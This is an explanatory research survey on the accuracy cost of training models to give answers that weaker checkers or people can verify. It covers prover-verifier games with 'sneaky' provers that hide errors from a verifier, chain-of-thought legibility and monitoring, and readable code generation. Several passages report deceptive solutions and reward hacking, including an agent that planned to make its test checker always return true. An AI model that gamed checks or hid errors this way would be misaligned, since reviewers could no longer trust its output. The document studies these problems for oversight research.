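A simple method reaches the limit. It starts from a good unrestricted grouping and makes random cuts until each centre is alone. In one example that shows where the sum comes from, a data point is at distance 1 from its own centre and at a much larger distance *D* from the nine others, with every centre in a different direction. A random cut separates a centre from the point with a probability proportional to that centre's distance. The first cut therefore removes the point's own centre with a probability of about 1/(9*D*). If it removes a distant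 centre instead, the next cut removes the point's own centre with a probability of about 1/(8*D*), and so on up to 1/*D*. These probabilities add up to about H(9)/*D*. Losing its own centre adds about *D* to the point's distance, so the expected increase is about H(9), on top of the original distance of 1. The hard part of the proof was to show that no other arrangement is worse.

No method could improve much on this for large *k*, because Gupta and colleagues also construct data for which every threshold tree has a clustering error at least about ln *k* times the optimum. They could prove these results because they had an exact definition of "readable" and allowed the error to rise. Code review has no agreed definition that exact. And where the specification is exact, a program can't be made slightly wrong to make it more readable, so any tradeoff would have to be in speed or effort.

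Even for clustering, how much a readable tree can worsen the result depends on details that seem minor, such as whether distances are squared. With ordinary distances, as in k-medians, the worst-case total rises by a factor that grows only slowly with the number of clusters, *k*, much as the optimistic view of code would predict. With *squared* distances, as in the more common k-means problem, that factor grows at least in proportion to *k*, and at most slightly faster. These are limits for the worst possible data, and practical data sets often have much better trees. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a k-medians tree whose total distance is within a factor of about half of ln *k* of the best tree's. Some data may therefore have a good, readable grouping that no efficient method is sure to find.

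## What training for checkable answers costs in accuracy

No one has derived the loss of accuracy for language models as exactly as for clustering, but experiments can estimate it. Researchers train one version of a model only to answer correctly and another to give correct answers that a weaker verifier can check. The legibility tax is the difference in how many problems the two versions solve. On school arithmetic, one training method produced a large tax and another produced almost none, so it is important to know what causes the loss.

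### A game between a prover and a verifier

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up this kind of training as a game between two neural networks. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. It rewards the prover, which is more powerful, whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. The prover therefore does best by helping the verifier when the correct answer is yes and misleading it when the correct answer is no.

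In one example, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier accepted them as evidence. When an image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained with a prover that always helped were easy to deceive.

The order of moves matters. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information about the answer, because the verifier would use any information against it. If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can settle on "always answer yes" for that question and never learn to check anything. The game works when the verifier has to commit first, before it sees the question. The verifier then does badly with a careless rule, because the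 prover will respond with whatever false evidence the rule lets through. Anil and colleagues proved that with this order, the game is in equilibrium (neither side can gain by changing its strategy) exactly when the checking is complete and sound.

The proof assumes that at least one of the available verifiers is complete and sound, and for hard code that assumption is in dispute. The theorem gives reason to expect that a well-designed game would lead to a reliable method for a limited reviewer to check the code if one exists, but no reason to think that one does.

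The word "tax" comes from research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) distinguishes the performance a model loses, the money and work alignment takes, and the delay before release. Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation the model needs at each use to recover it. If the model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but a tenfold or hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. The legibility tax is a performance tax, but the experiments report it as lost accuracy, which is harder to compare with a reviewer's hours than extra computation is.

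### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI extended the game from yes-or-no questions to written solutions. Both players were models from the GPT-4 family. The prover reads a grade-school word problem and writes a step-by-step solution with a final answer. The verifier, usually a much smaller model, reads the problem and the solution and scores how convincing the solution is. The researchers know the true answers, so a simple program can check whether each solution ends with the right number.

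The same prover plays two roles, set by the prompt. Its reward is highest for a convincing solution that is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. Completeness also requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly, and soundness must hold against any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues did not expect real models to achieve either perfectly, so they looked for high scores on completeness and, for soundness, resistance to a limited set of attacks.

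Each round of training starts with the verifier, which sees pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct one above the incorrect one. The prover then trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. Both models return to their original state before the next round. Only the verifier's training data changes, which now includes solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. A trick that fooled the verifier in round two can then become a training example in round three. The researchers also split the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same one.

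Of the three rewards tested for the prover, Signed Relative Convincingness worked best. It compares each solution with the others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Suppose, with invented figures, that the helpful prover writes four solutions whose convincingness scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3 relative to the average. If the solution with 3 is correct, it gets a reward of 3. If the solution with 1 is incorrect, it gets −1. The two solutions below average get −1 each, even if they are correct. The sneaky role works the same way with correct and incorrect swapped. This reward deliberately puts being convincing ahead of being correct, which is one way that training for checkable answers can reduce accuracy, since a correct solution that the small model can't follow gets no more reward than a wrong one.

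Another reward, Correctness-Gated Convincingness, has the opposite priority. A solution whose correctness matches the prover's role earns the verifier's score, and any other solution earns a fixed penalty of −2. Training went worse with this reward. Kirchner and colleagues think that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise which role had written a solution instead of checking it. They trained a very small model to identify the role from the text, and with this reward it could tell the roles apart throughout training. With the better reward, it could do so by the end of the first round but did no better than chance by the last. The remaining reward had no roles and depended only on the verifier's score. It made the verifier somewhat harder to fool, but there was no good evidence that it helped people.

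The sneaky solutions show the kinds of errors the verifier had to catch. In an early one, about how many glasses of lemonade a boy has left, the text digresses to the relatives of people who sell lemonade. In one from late in round three, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet and split the bill. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. The rest of the working is sound, which makes the error much like a wrong boundary in an otherwise correct function.

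### Forty-five seconds per solution

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model for correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. By about 8,000 training steps, they were hitting the length limit, and accuracy fell sharply.

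The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. For each problem they could see up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each version of the prover, so guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers left out problems on which a prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect, around a third of the problems in each round. They also dropped four contractors who did no better than chance. That left 15,983 judgements.

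The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model wrote them. They were slower and made more mistakes with solutions from the model trained for correctness alone. Over the rounds of checkability training, they became faster and more accurate again, and by the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and that of the model trained for correctness alone at 80%.

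This is good evidence that training can *create* opacity, because the problems and the contractors stayed the same and only the writing changed. It is also encouraging that training against a small model carried over to people, which Kirchner and colleagues found surprising.

The evidence about deliberate deception is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that people found the sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could have caused the decline, although practice would have hidden it. The incorrect solutions in the main test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, and a reviewer who catches honest mistakes in clear text may still miss an error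 that someone has worked to hide.

Training for correctness alone reduced legibility most on questions that the model could not reliably solve. This does not establish that opacity is inherent and grows with difficulty, because these were still school problems, and a model that gets a question right only some of the time may also write a muddled solution to it.

### How weak the verifier should be

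Checkability training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computation used to train the base model. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover was both weak and hard to read. One of its solutions starts with repeated sentences about introducing useful notations, then gives people's ages in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool from round to round.

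Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, since they tuned the mix of training data for only one verifier size with this reward. The human judgements for the equal-sized verifier also come from the flawed pilot.

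Among the sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack them. After the first round, none of these provers learned to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack still succeeded against a verifier with a thousandth of that compute until round four. The verifiers also got better at choosing a correct solution from a large batch in which half were wrong. A team could use such a verifier to choose among code changes that an agent proposes.

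If these results held for code, training a coding agent against a reviewing model of equal strength would do little for human reviewers. A weaker model would be a better stand-in for them, if it were not too weak. On school arithmetic, the verifiers in the range that worked happened to produce solutions that also helped people who had 45 seconds to check them. No one knows whether the same range would help a professional reviewer who has half an hour and a problem that is hard for her.

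### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues warned that they might have overstated how much accuracy is lost by training for checkable answers. Their model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader, so requirements on the explanation could interfere with solving the problem. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without those requirements and training another to rewrite the solution. They also noted that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

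Kim and Lee built the two-model version. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it. A translator reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution meant to be easier to check. The translation is faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones across both of the translator's roles.

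The translator's objective is the average over all problems of ½·r(v, f) + ½·r(v′, w). Here v and v′ are the verifier's scores for the faithful and sneaky texts, f is 1 if the faithful text keeps the solver's answer and 0 otherwise, and w is 1 if the sneaky text ends with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The function r is always higher when its second value is 1, and in those cases it rises with the verifier's score. For the faithful role, keeping the solver's answer therefore matters more than being convincing. In practice, Kim and Lee used a slightly different reward. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that scores above average gets a penalty that grows with its score, which discourages very convincing defences of wrong answers.

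Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to be correct on every problem, but Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation whenever its answer is correct. Their definition is closer to what a code reviewer needs. It allows a model to be fully checkable and still get many problems wrong, as long as the verifier rejects those answers. They prove that the equilibria of their game are exactly the faithful, checkable translators. As in the earlier work, the proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

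They tested this on 1,024 grade-school problems. The base model, Llama-2-7b-chat, solved 9.6% of them, and the trained solver solved 57.0%. The translator scored 56.9%, one problem fewer than the solver. When Kim and Lee trained the same base model with a version of the ordinary game, it scored 22.3%. Compared with the trained solver, accuracy was about 35 percentage points lower with the ordinary game and almost unchanged with the split.

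The 56.9% is less impressive than it looks, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A translator that copied the answer and wrote nonsense above it would score just as well, so the figure shows only that the translator can copy. Whether the text above the answer became easier to check is harder to establish, and Kim and Lee had no human judges to test it. They report only that translations generally became shorter and more structured during training.

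A single sample, which Kim and Lee chose to print, suggests that shorter isn't always better. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. Before training, the translator multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds, it worked out the 42 and the 126 and then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator, also after eight rounds, showed the same two steps and answered 126. Because the working is the same for the right answer and the wrong one, a reader has to go back to the question and do the last step alone. The equivalent in code would be an unstated justification.

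The 22.3% figure also has problems. In the ordinary game, everything the prover wrote was part of the proof, so it couldn't reason before it started. The translator, by contrast, could draw on up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a solver's working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the tax they measured. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover reason privately before it writes. They also stopped the ordinary game at round four, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one, but ran the split version for eight rounds. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards, with 7 billion parameters in the solver and translator and 1.5 billion in the verifier.

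The split also takes more computation, because each answer needs two texts instead of one. If the translation is as long as the solution, the computation per answer roughly doubles, which is about a 100% tax on Leike's scale. This may well be worth it for code that people will maintain for years.

### Why the tax on school arithmetic is accidental

Grade-school problems have short solutions that most adults can follow, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the solutions in their dataset as quite standardised. So whenever the model trained only for correctness gets a problem right, a readable solution with the same answer exists. The 20 points that Kirchner's helpful prover lost must therefore come from the training method and are not essential. Possible causes include a reward that penalises correct but unconvincing solutions, the lack of private working, and the use of one network for both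 roles, which Kirchner and colleagues suspect lowers the helpful prover's accuracy at the end of each round.

This supports the optimistic view of opaque code only on easier problems, while the rival views differ mainly on hard ones. Distinguishing them would require repeating the experiment on steadily harder problems and measuring what share of the correct translations a weak verifier accepts without also accepting wrong ones. A faithful translator's accuracy wouldn't distinguish the views, because it would match the solver's at every level of difficulty. If the share of correct translations accepted fell as the problems got harder, however good the translator was, that would suggest that the opacity is inherent.

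Neither experiment used code. Kirchner and colleagues show a sorting program, adapted from Wikipedia, only to illustrate how a very capable AI might write efficient code that people can't read. They would like to extend the method to coding, among other areas.

The extension to code isn't straightforward, because faithfulness is much harder to check there. In arithmetic, a program checks it by comparing two numbers. If a translator rewrites code, the new version has to behave like the old one on every input, and Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that could always confirm this. Tests would catch some differences. The translator could instead leave the code alone and add an explanation, but someone would then have to check that the explanation is true. Kim and Lee's faithfulness condition doesn't help with that, since a translation with false steps and the right final number passes it.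 Rewarding a model for code quality is different again, because code can score well on style and still be hard to verify.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) does train a model on code against a verifier, though a very different kind of verifier. The model receives a formal specification and writes a program along with the extra proof code that verification needs. Verus, a tool that verifies programs in a subset of Rust, then accepts or rejects the result. Any program Verus accepts meets its specification, so a sneaky prover would have nothing to exploit except a bad specification. But the reward depends only on passing Verus, which doesn't require meaningful variable names or an argument that a person could follow.

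The game itself can also be changed. In the arithmetic experiments, the prover writes one text and the verifier judges it without asking questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the game to several provers and verifiers that exchange messages, including versions in which two provers compete in front of a verifier. Kirchner and colleagues expected that with more rounds of exchange, training would need far fewer examples. A human reviewer benefits in the same way from being able to ask the author why a line is there.

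### Whether unreadable reasoning helps accuracy

As Kirchner's correctness-only model became more accurate, its text became less readable. If the unreadable text helped it find the answers, a model that has to write its reasoning in readable text will solve fewer problems, and only a translator can avoid that loss. If the text became unreadable only because nothing in training kept it readable, requiring clear working would reduce accuracy very little. Most of the evidence on this concerns the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it gives an answer.

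Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that several models wrote reasoning that was partly gibberish. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the DeepSeek R1 part of the experiment with Jose's code, changing only the company that hosted the model. R1 attempted each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times, and GPT-4o scored how illegible its reasoning was. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no attempt scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of Jose's had scored above 7.

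Accuracy improved along with legibility. The share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, and the share of wrong ones fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. On the questions where Jose's copy of R1 had written its least legible reasoning, it was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for the other copy. The simplest explanation is that the first company had set up the model badly, which damaged both its reasoning and its answers. Jose accepted that the faulty setup had contaminated the results. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and warns about relying on a language model to judge legibility.

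Jose cautioned that gibberish could be worse than clear reasoning but still better than no reasoning, in which case the model would be getting some use out of text that nobody can monitor. Jose had also sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. The more legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others. If unreadable reasoning gave a large general advantage, it should have shown up in these results, although they may suffer from the same faulty setup.

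The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contains strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and nobody blames the hosting company for them. In the discussion under *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, on the forum LessWrong, some participants argue that rewarding a model only for its answers makes word meanings drift unless the developer acts to prevent it. Others point out that many models from other companies, including some more capable than o3, reason in fairly ordinary English, which suggests to them that o3's style is an accident of how OpenAI trained it. The reply is that the other companies may have trained their models to stay readable, and outsiders can't tell whether they did.

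Two of the participants who disagree most about drift agree that the heavy repetition in o3's reasoning is probably useless. One of them reports that it became common during safety training, which came after the training that made the model capable. Before safety training, the wording was less repetitive but had already drifted. Later models may also drift. According to OpenAI's documentation for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, quoted by one participant, 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones.

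If models' reasoning drifts away from readable language, developers have to work to keep it readable, but that doesn't by itself mean that readable reasoning is less accurate. Capable models do reason in plain English, which is evidence against a large loss of accuracy. The evidence would be stronger if the companies disclosed how they achieved this and what they gave up to do it.

A text in perfect English can also leave out something the reader needs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, whether the text includes everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The library translation is perfectly legible, but its coverage is poor because it leaves out the addition.

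Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested something close to coverage without asking anyone's opinion of the text. They collected about 84,000 reasoning texts by 12 open models on competition mathematics, science questions and law-school logic puzzles. They gave the opening of each text to a much weaker model, let it finish the problem and recorded whether it got the right answer. They repeated this with longer and longer openings. A text scores well if it helps the weaker model throughout, not only once the answer is apparent.

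More accurate models tended to write slightly less useful texts, with a correlation of −0.35, but with only 12 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81%, came near the bottom for usefulness. There are clear exceptions to the trend, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the three most accurate models and came first for usefulness. Its texts were long and repetitive, as were several others that scored well, so thoroughness seems to help a weak reader more than brevity does. A human reviewer with 45 seconds, however, may want the same steps in a tenth of the space.

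Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved, so the models were explaining the same correct answers. Any differences in how much the explanations helped a weaker reader therefore come from the writing and reflect accidental complexity. This choice also excludes every problem that only the strongest models could solve, which is where essential complexity would show.

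## Experiments on making generated code readable

A model has far more freedom in how it writes its answer to a coding task than to a school arithmetic problem, and researchers have tried several ways of using that freedom to make code more readable. Some ask for readable code in the prompt or reward it in training. Others generate several versions and keep the cleanest, or rewrite code that already works. Most of the experiments measure readability automatically, and very few timed people working on the code.

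### Asking for readable code

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, faster or more secure. Only 70 of the studies measured any of these qualities other than the one the technique targeted. For nearly three in ten of the techniques that improved their target, the studies did not report correctness. To compare techniques fairly, Kadam then ran ten of them on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. Every technique got the same number of requests to the model per task, set at one, four, eight or sixteen.

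Kadam measured readability mainly by the number of maintainability issues, such as unused variables and overly long functions, per 1,000 lines of code. Static analyzers, which inspect code without running it, counted these issues. Kadam also measured cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branching and nesting, and collected ratings on a five-point scale from two AI models and from people.

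Adding an instruction about quality to the prompt increased the number of issues. With one call, the four models produced between 21 and 29 issues per 1,000 lines without the instruction, and 4 to 7 more with it. The programs were also 9 to 14% longer, so issues per program rose too. Asking the model to plan the program first also raised the count. Cognitive complexity and the AI ratings hardly changed.

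This doesn't show that models ignore requests for readable code, because the experiment added a general request to prompts that already contained a specific one. Kadam took these tasks from RACE and NoFunEval, two collections whose prompts include a requirement about matters such as naming, length or comments. In an earlier experiment that Kadam describes, telling a model to act as a developer who follows best practices for maintainability led to fewer issues and lower complexity, with slightly lower correctness. Putting examples in the prompt had the opposite effect. Specific requests also have limits. When RACE's prompts included five requirements at once, almost all models scored near zero for code that was correct and met every requirement.

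Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt in finer steps in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*. They added or removed elements such as examples, a persona or a description of the desired style in prompts for 328 short programming problems, producing 5,248 prompts for Claude 4.6. The elements most strongly linked to readable code were the function's signature (its name, inputs and types), a list of things to avoid, and the style description. Overall, though, the prompt had only a limited effect.

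### Choosing among several versions

In Kadam's experiments, best-of-*n* sampling did at least as well as most of the other methods, and it is simpler. The model answers the same prompt *n* times. A ranking program then discards the answers that fail the public tests (the examples given in the task) and keeps the one with the fewest and least serious analyzer issues. With four calls, this reduced the issues in Opus 5.5's code from 21.4 to 15.3 per 1,000 lines. The other models' counts fell by 7 to 8.

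The ranking program selects for low issue counts, so a fairer comparison uses measures the ranking doesn't use. Kadam used four: cognitive complexity, an AI rating, and two sets of tests for code that must both work and be secure. Across four models, this gave 16 comparisons for each rival technique. Best-of-four matched or beat each of quality prompts, planning, self-criticism, a second model acting as reviewer, and retrieved style guides in at least 13 of the 16.

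Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. Of these, 51 improved their targets over a single answer, but only one beat best-of-*n* on its main target by more than the margin of error. With 66 comparisons, about two would do so by chance. Another 22 did worse than best-of-*n*. Much of the benefit researchers attributed to their techniques may therefore come from the extra model calls.

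Best-of-*n* makes code more readable by using more computation rather than sacrificing accuracy. A model that has to solve a problem and make the same text readable may solve fewer problems, as happened in the arithmetic experiments. With best-of-*n*, the model writes every version without having to make it readable, and one is selected for readability afterwards.

In an invented example, a model solves a problem in 80% of its attempts, and a quarter of its correct programs are readable, so a single attempt has a 20% chance of being both correct and readable. If *p* is the chance that an attempt is correct and *s* is the share of correct programs that are readable, the chance that *n* independent attempts include at least one correct, readable program is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. In this example, that is 59% for four attempts and 97% for sixteen. If the selection step can reliably identify correct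 programs, accuracy doesn't fall, because that step can choose an unreadable correct program when there is no readable one. Sixteen attempts take sixteen times the computation of one, which is a tax of 1,500% on Leike's scale.

The method fails if the selection step can't identify a correct program. Suppose the public tests for the power-of-two function check only 1, 8 and 12. The bit trick without `n > 0` passes all three and is simpler than the correct version, so a ranking that favours simplicity picks the wrong program. Each additional attempt gives the model another chance to write a simple but wrong program that passes the public tests. Best-of-*n* solved fewer problems with both Gemma models on HumanEval+, one collection of short tasks, as Kadam raised the number of attempts.

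Sampling also takes many attempts when readable solutions are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 is both correct and readable, it takes about 700 attempts to have an even chance of getting one. If all 700 fail, nobody can tell whether readable solutions to the problem are rare or don't exist.

### Feedback from an analyzer

A model can also revise its code in response to analyzers. Kadam tested a loop in which the analyzers report up to three issues per round and the model rewrites the program. The system keeps the new version only if it still passes the public tests and has fewer issues. On every model, the loop produced code with 61 to 64% fewer maintainability issues than a single answer.

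The loop's code had about half as many issues as best-of-four's, yet people rated the two about equally, and one AI rater preferred best-of-four on all four models. Across individual programs, human ratings rose as the issue count fell, with a correlation of −0.81. The count seems to be a fair guide to readability until a model tries to reduce it. The human raters, Kadam and colleagues from the same company, scored readability but didn't have to find errors, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether the code was reviewable.

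The loop also appeared to reduce accuracy. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, its success rate was lower than that of a single answer by 9.94 percentage points with the larger Gemma model, 6.17 with Opus 5.5 and 5.05 with the smaller Gemma model. Only gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the four on this test, improved. Models have probably seen the HumanEval+ problems in training, so Kadam repeated the comparison on programming contests held after 1 July 2026, by which time all four models had finished training. On those contests, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

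The results for the larger Gemma model depend heavily on the measure used. Every method in this table except the single answer was allowed up to four calls.

| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | AI rating (1–5) | HumanEval+ solved | New contests solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.5 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Quality prompt, best of four | 24.7 | 4.03 | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
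| Analyzer loop | 10.2 | 3.94 | 86.1% | 28.5% |

The margin of error on the contests was about six points, which could have hidden a small loss but not one of 9.94 points. The loss may have appeared only on HumanEval+ because the model had prior exposure to that benchmark, or because a model that already solves 96% of the problems has more room to get worse than to improve.

The analyzer loop did lower Opus 5.5's accuracy on one set of new tasks, DeepSWE, which consists of 113 larger tasks in real code repositories. Its makers released it about a month after Opus 5.5's training data ended. Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of the tasks in a single run and 66.2% with the analyzer loop, a difference larger than the margin of error. Planning, self-criticism and retrieval also reduced its score. With best-of-four it solved 71.9%, a drop within the margin of error. The other three models in the main comparison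 solved fewer than one task in five and showed no clear change. Repeated revision for quality may well make a strong model somewhat less accurate on the tasks closest to professional work.

### Rewards for quality

Developers could also train a model to write readable code from the start, which would avoid the extra calls, but the model may find an easier way to earn the reward. When Yao and colleagues developed the REAL training method in 2025, they found that rewarding quality alone led the model to produce empty code or comments. Empty code can score well on quality because it has no confusing names or deep nesting. Kadam describes a similar case in which effectively empty output scored 100% on a standard maintainability index.

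REAL therefore rewards correctness as well as quality, which rules out empty programs but not every kind of cheating. In a training run at a leading AI developer, an agent planned to pass its tests by making the function that checked its work always return true. A program can also list the right outputs for the test inputs without handling any others properly. Such a program may look tidy, and an analyzer may find nothing wrong with it.

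Kadam trained two Gemma models with reinforcement learning, rewarding only code that passed its tests and had no analyzer issues. With best-of-four selection after training, the models produced 13 to 14 issues per 1,000 lines, compared with 27 to 29 for single answers before training. Correctness on the new contests didn't change measurably. On HumanEval+, the larger model lost 7.7 points and the smaller one gained 3.7, though the gain was within the margin of error. Although the code had fewer analyzer issues, its AI ratings stayed close to those for ordinary best-of-four selection.

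Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, adjust a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it writes code, without changing its weights. They collect pairs of examples that differ in one respect, such as clear and obscure names, and record how the activations differ between them. These differences define a direction, and adding some of it at chosen layers pushes the model towards clearer names. They extract separate directions for comments, naming and simple branching, and keep them at right angles so that strengthening one interferes less with the others.

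Gao and colleagues build on earlier work which found that the intended effect of this kind of steering grows in proportion to its strength, while the damage to the model's general ability grows with the square of the strength. Halving the strength would then halve the benefit but cut the damage to a quarter, so a small gain in readability should reduce accuracy very little. They derive a minimum for the gain in readability and a maximum for the loss of correctness. Their theory, however, concerns how well a model answers questions about code, such as whether a program is readable. In a pilot with one model, better answers to these questions correlated with a stronger tendency to write readable code.

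### Generated code beside an expert's

These methods show that some complexity can be removed, but not how much is left. One way to estimate that is to compare different solutions to the same task. Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that the more contest problems a model solved, the fewer maintainability issues its code had, with a correlation of −0.96. The models had the same tasks, so the extra issues in the weaker models' code didn't come from the problems. Stronger models' code also got higher readability ratings from AI, though it was hardly any faster.

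A correct solution by a human expert can serve the same purpose. For example, if a reviewer needs 60 minutes for a model's program and 36 for an expert's program that does the same thing, at least 24 of the 60 minutes, or 40%, are accidental. The essential part may take less than 36 minutes, because the expert's program may contain clutter too. If a colleague later finds a version that takes 12 minutes, the lower bound on the accidental share of the model's program rises to 80%. If the model's program had also taken 36 minutes, comparing it with the expert's would have shown no accidental complexity, even though 24 of those minutes were removable.

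*Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) compared Java programs from four older models with reference solutions by textbook authors and professional programmers. It counted code smells, which are patterns that suggest a program will be hard to maintain. The generated programs had 63% more smells on average, ranging from 42% more for Falcon to 85% more for Codex. Most of the excess was in small-scale implementation rather than in design. About 39% of the smells in the generated code (0.63 divided by 1.63) were therefore more than the task required.

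The excess was larger for more complex tasks and for advanced topics such as object-oriented programming. The models' code and the human solutions thus became less alike as these tasks got harder. If most of the difficulty of hard problems were essential, one would expect the opposite, because both would have to contain the same unavoidable complexity. But the human solutions also had more smells on the tasks where the models' solutions did. Harder problems may require some complexity in any solution, or people may write messier code for them.

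The models in this comparison are several generations old, and smells are a rough measure. Paul and colleagues cite a check in which two human annotators both confirmed only 62.7% of a sample of automatically detected issues. Counting smells per program also makes longer programs look worse, even if the extra lines are easy to follow. Shorter code can also be harder to follow. Dou and colleagues, whom Kadam cites, found that models tended to write shorter but more complicated code than the reference solutions.

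With newer models, most of the gap in readability has disappeared, at least as Ye and colleagues measure it. They gave 2,735 Python tasks to GPT-5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek-v4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, and compared the results with solutions from before 2022, to make sure that people had written them. The tasks included 1,735 problems from the practice site LeetCode, where the human solution was the one with the most user votes, and 1,000 functions from open-source projects. A statistical model scored each program's readability from its wording, layout and structure. The generated program scored higher than the human one in 51% of the LeetCode comparisons and 57% of the open-source ones.

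The human solutions give only an upper limit on essential complexity, so generated code with the same score may still contain accidental complexity. The score can also be wrong. Ye and colleagues developed it on 360 pieces of code that people had labelled as readable or not, and in testing it matched the labels 77.5% of the time. They had no tests to run for the open-source functions, so some of the generated code may have scored well because it left out cases that the original handled.

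The human and generated programs had different faults. Ye and colleagues examined 1,000 pairs by hand, each matching a human program with the highest-scoring of the five models' programs, and recorded what made the less readable one worse. In human code, the most common faults were missing comments and inconsistent style. Generated code more often had unnecessarily complex structure, comments that repeated what was clear from the code, and calls to unfamiliar libraries. Without a comment, a reviewer may not know why the code works, and a redundant comment takes time to read without explaining it. This is a problem for methods that reward more comments, including Gao's steering, which treats high comment density as a sign of readability.

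### Rewriting code that already works

Refactoring means changing how code is written without changing what it does. If models could do it reliably, a developer could generate correct code first and make it readable later. Recent benchmarks suggest that they can't yet. Kadam reports the results of several:

- In SWE-Refactor, which has 1,099 refactoring tasks in Java, a Codex agent succeeded on 39.4% of those that combined several changes.
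- In SWE-NFI, even in the best case, only 70.0% of valid agent outputs made the intended kind of improvement and preserved what the code did.
- In SmellBench, the researchers deliberately added 294 smells to existing code, and the best score for eliminating them was 50.34.

The smells in SmellBench were accidental complexity, because the researchers added them to code that didn't have them. The agents still left many of them in place. So a model's failure to simplify a program is weak evidence that the program can't be simplified.

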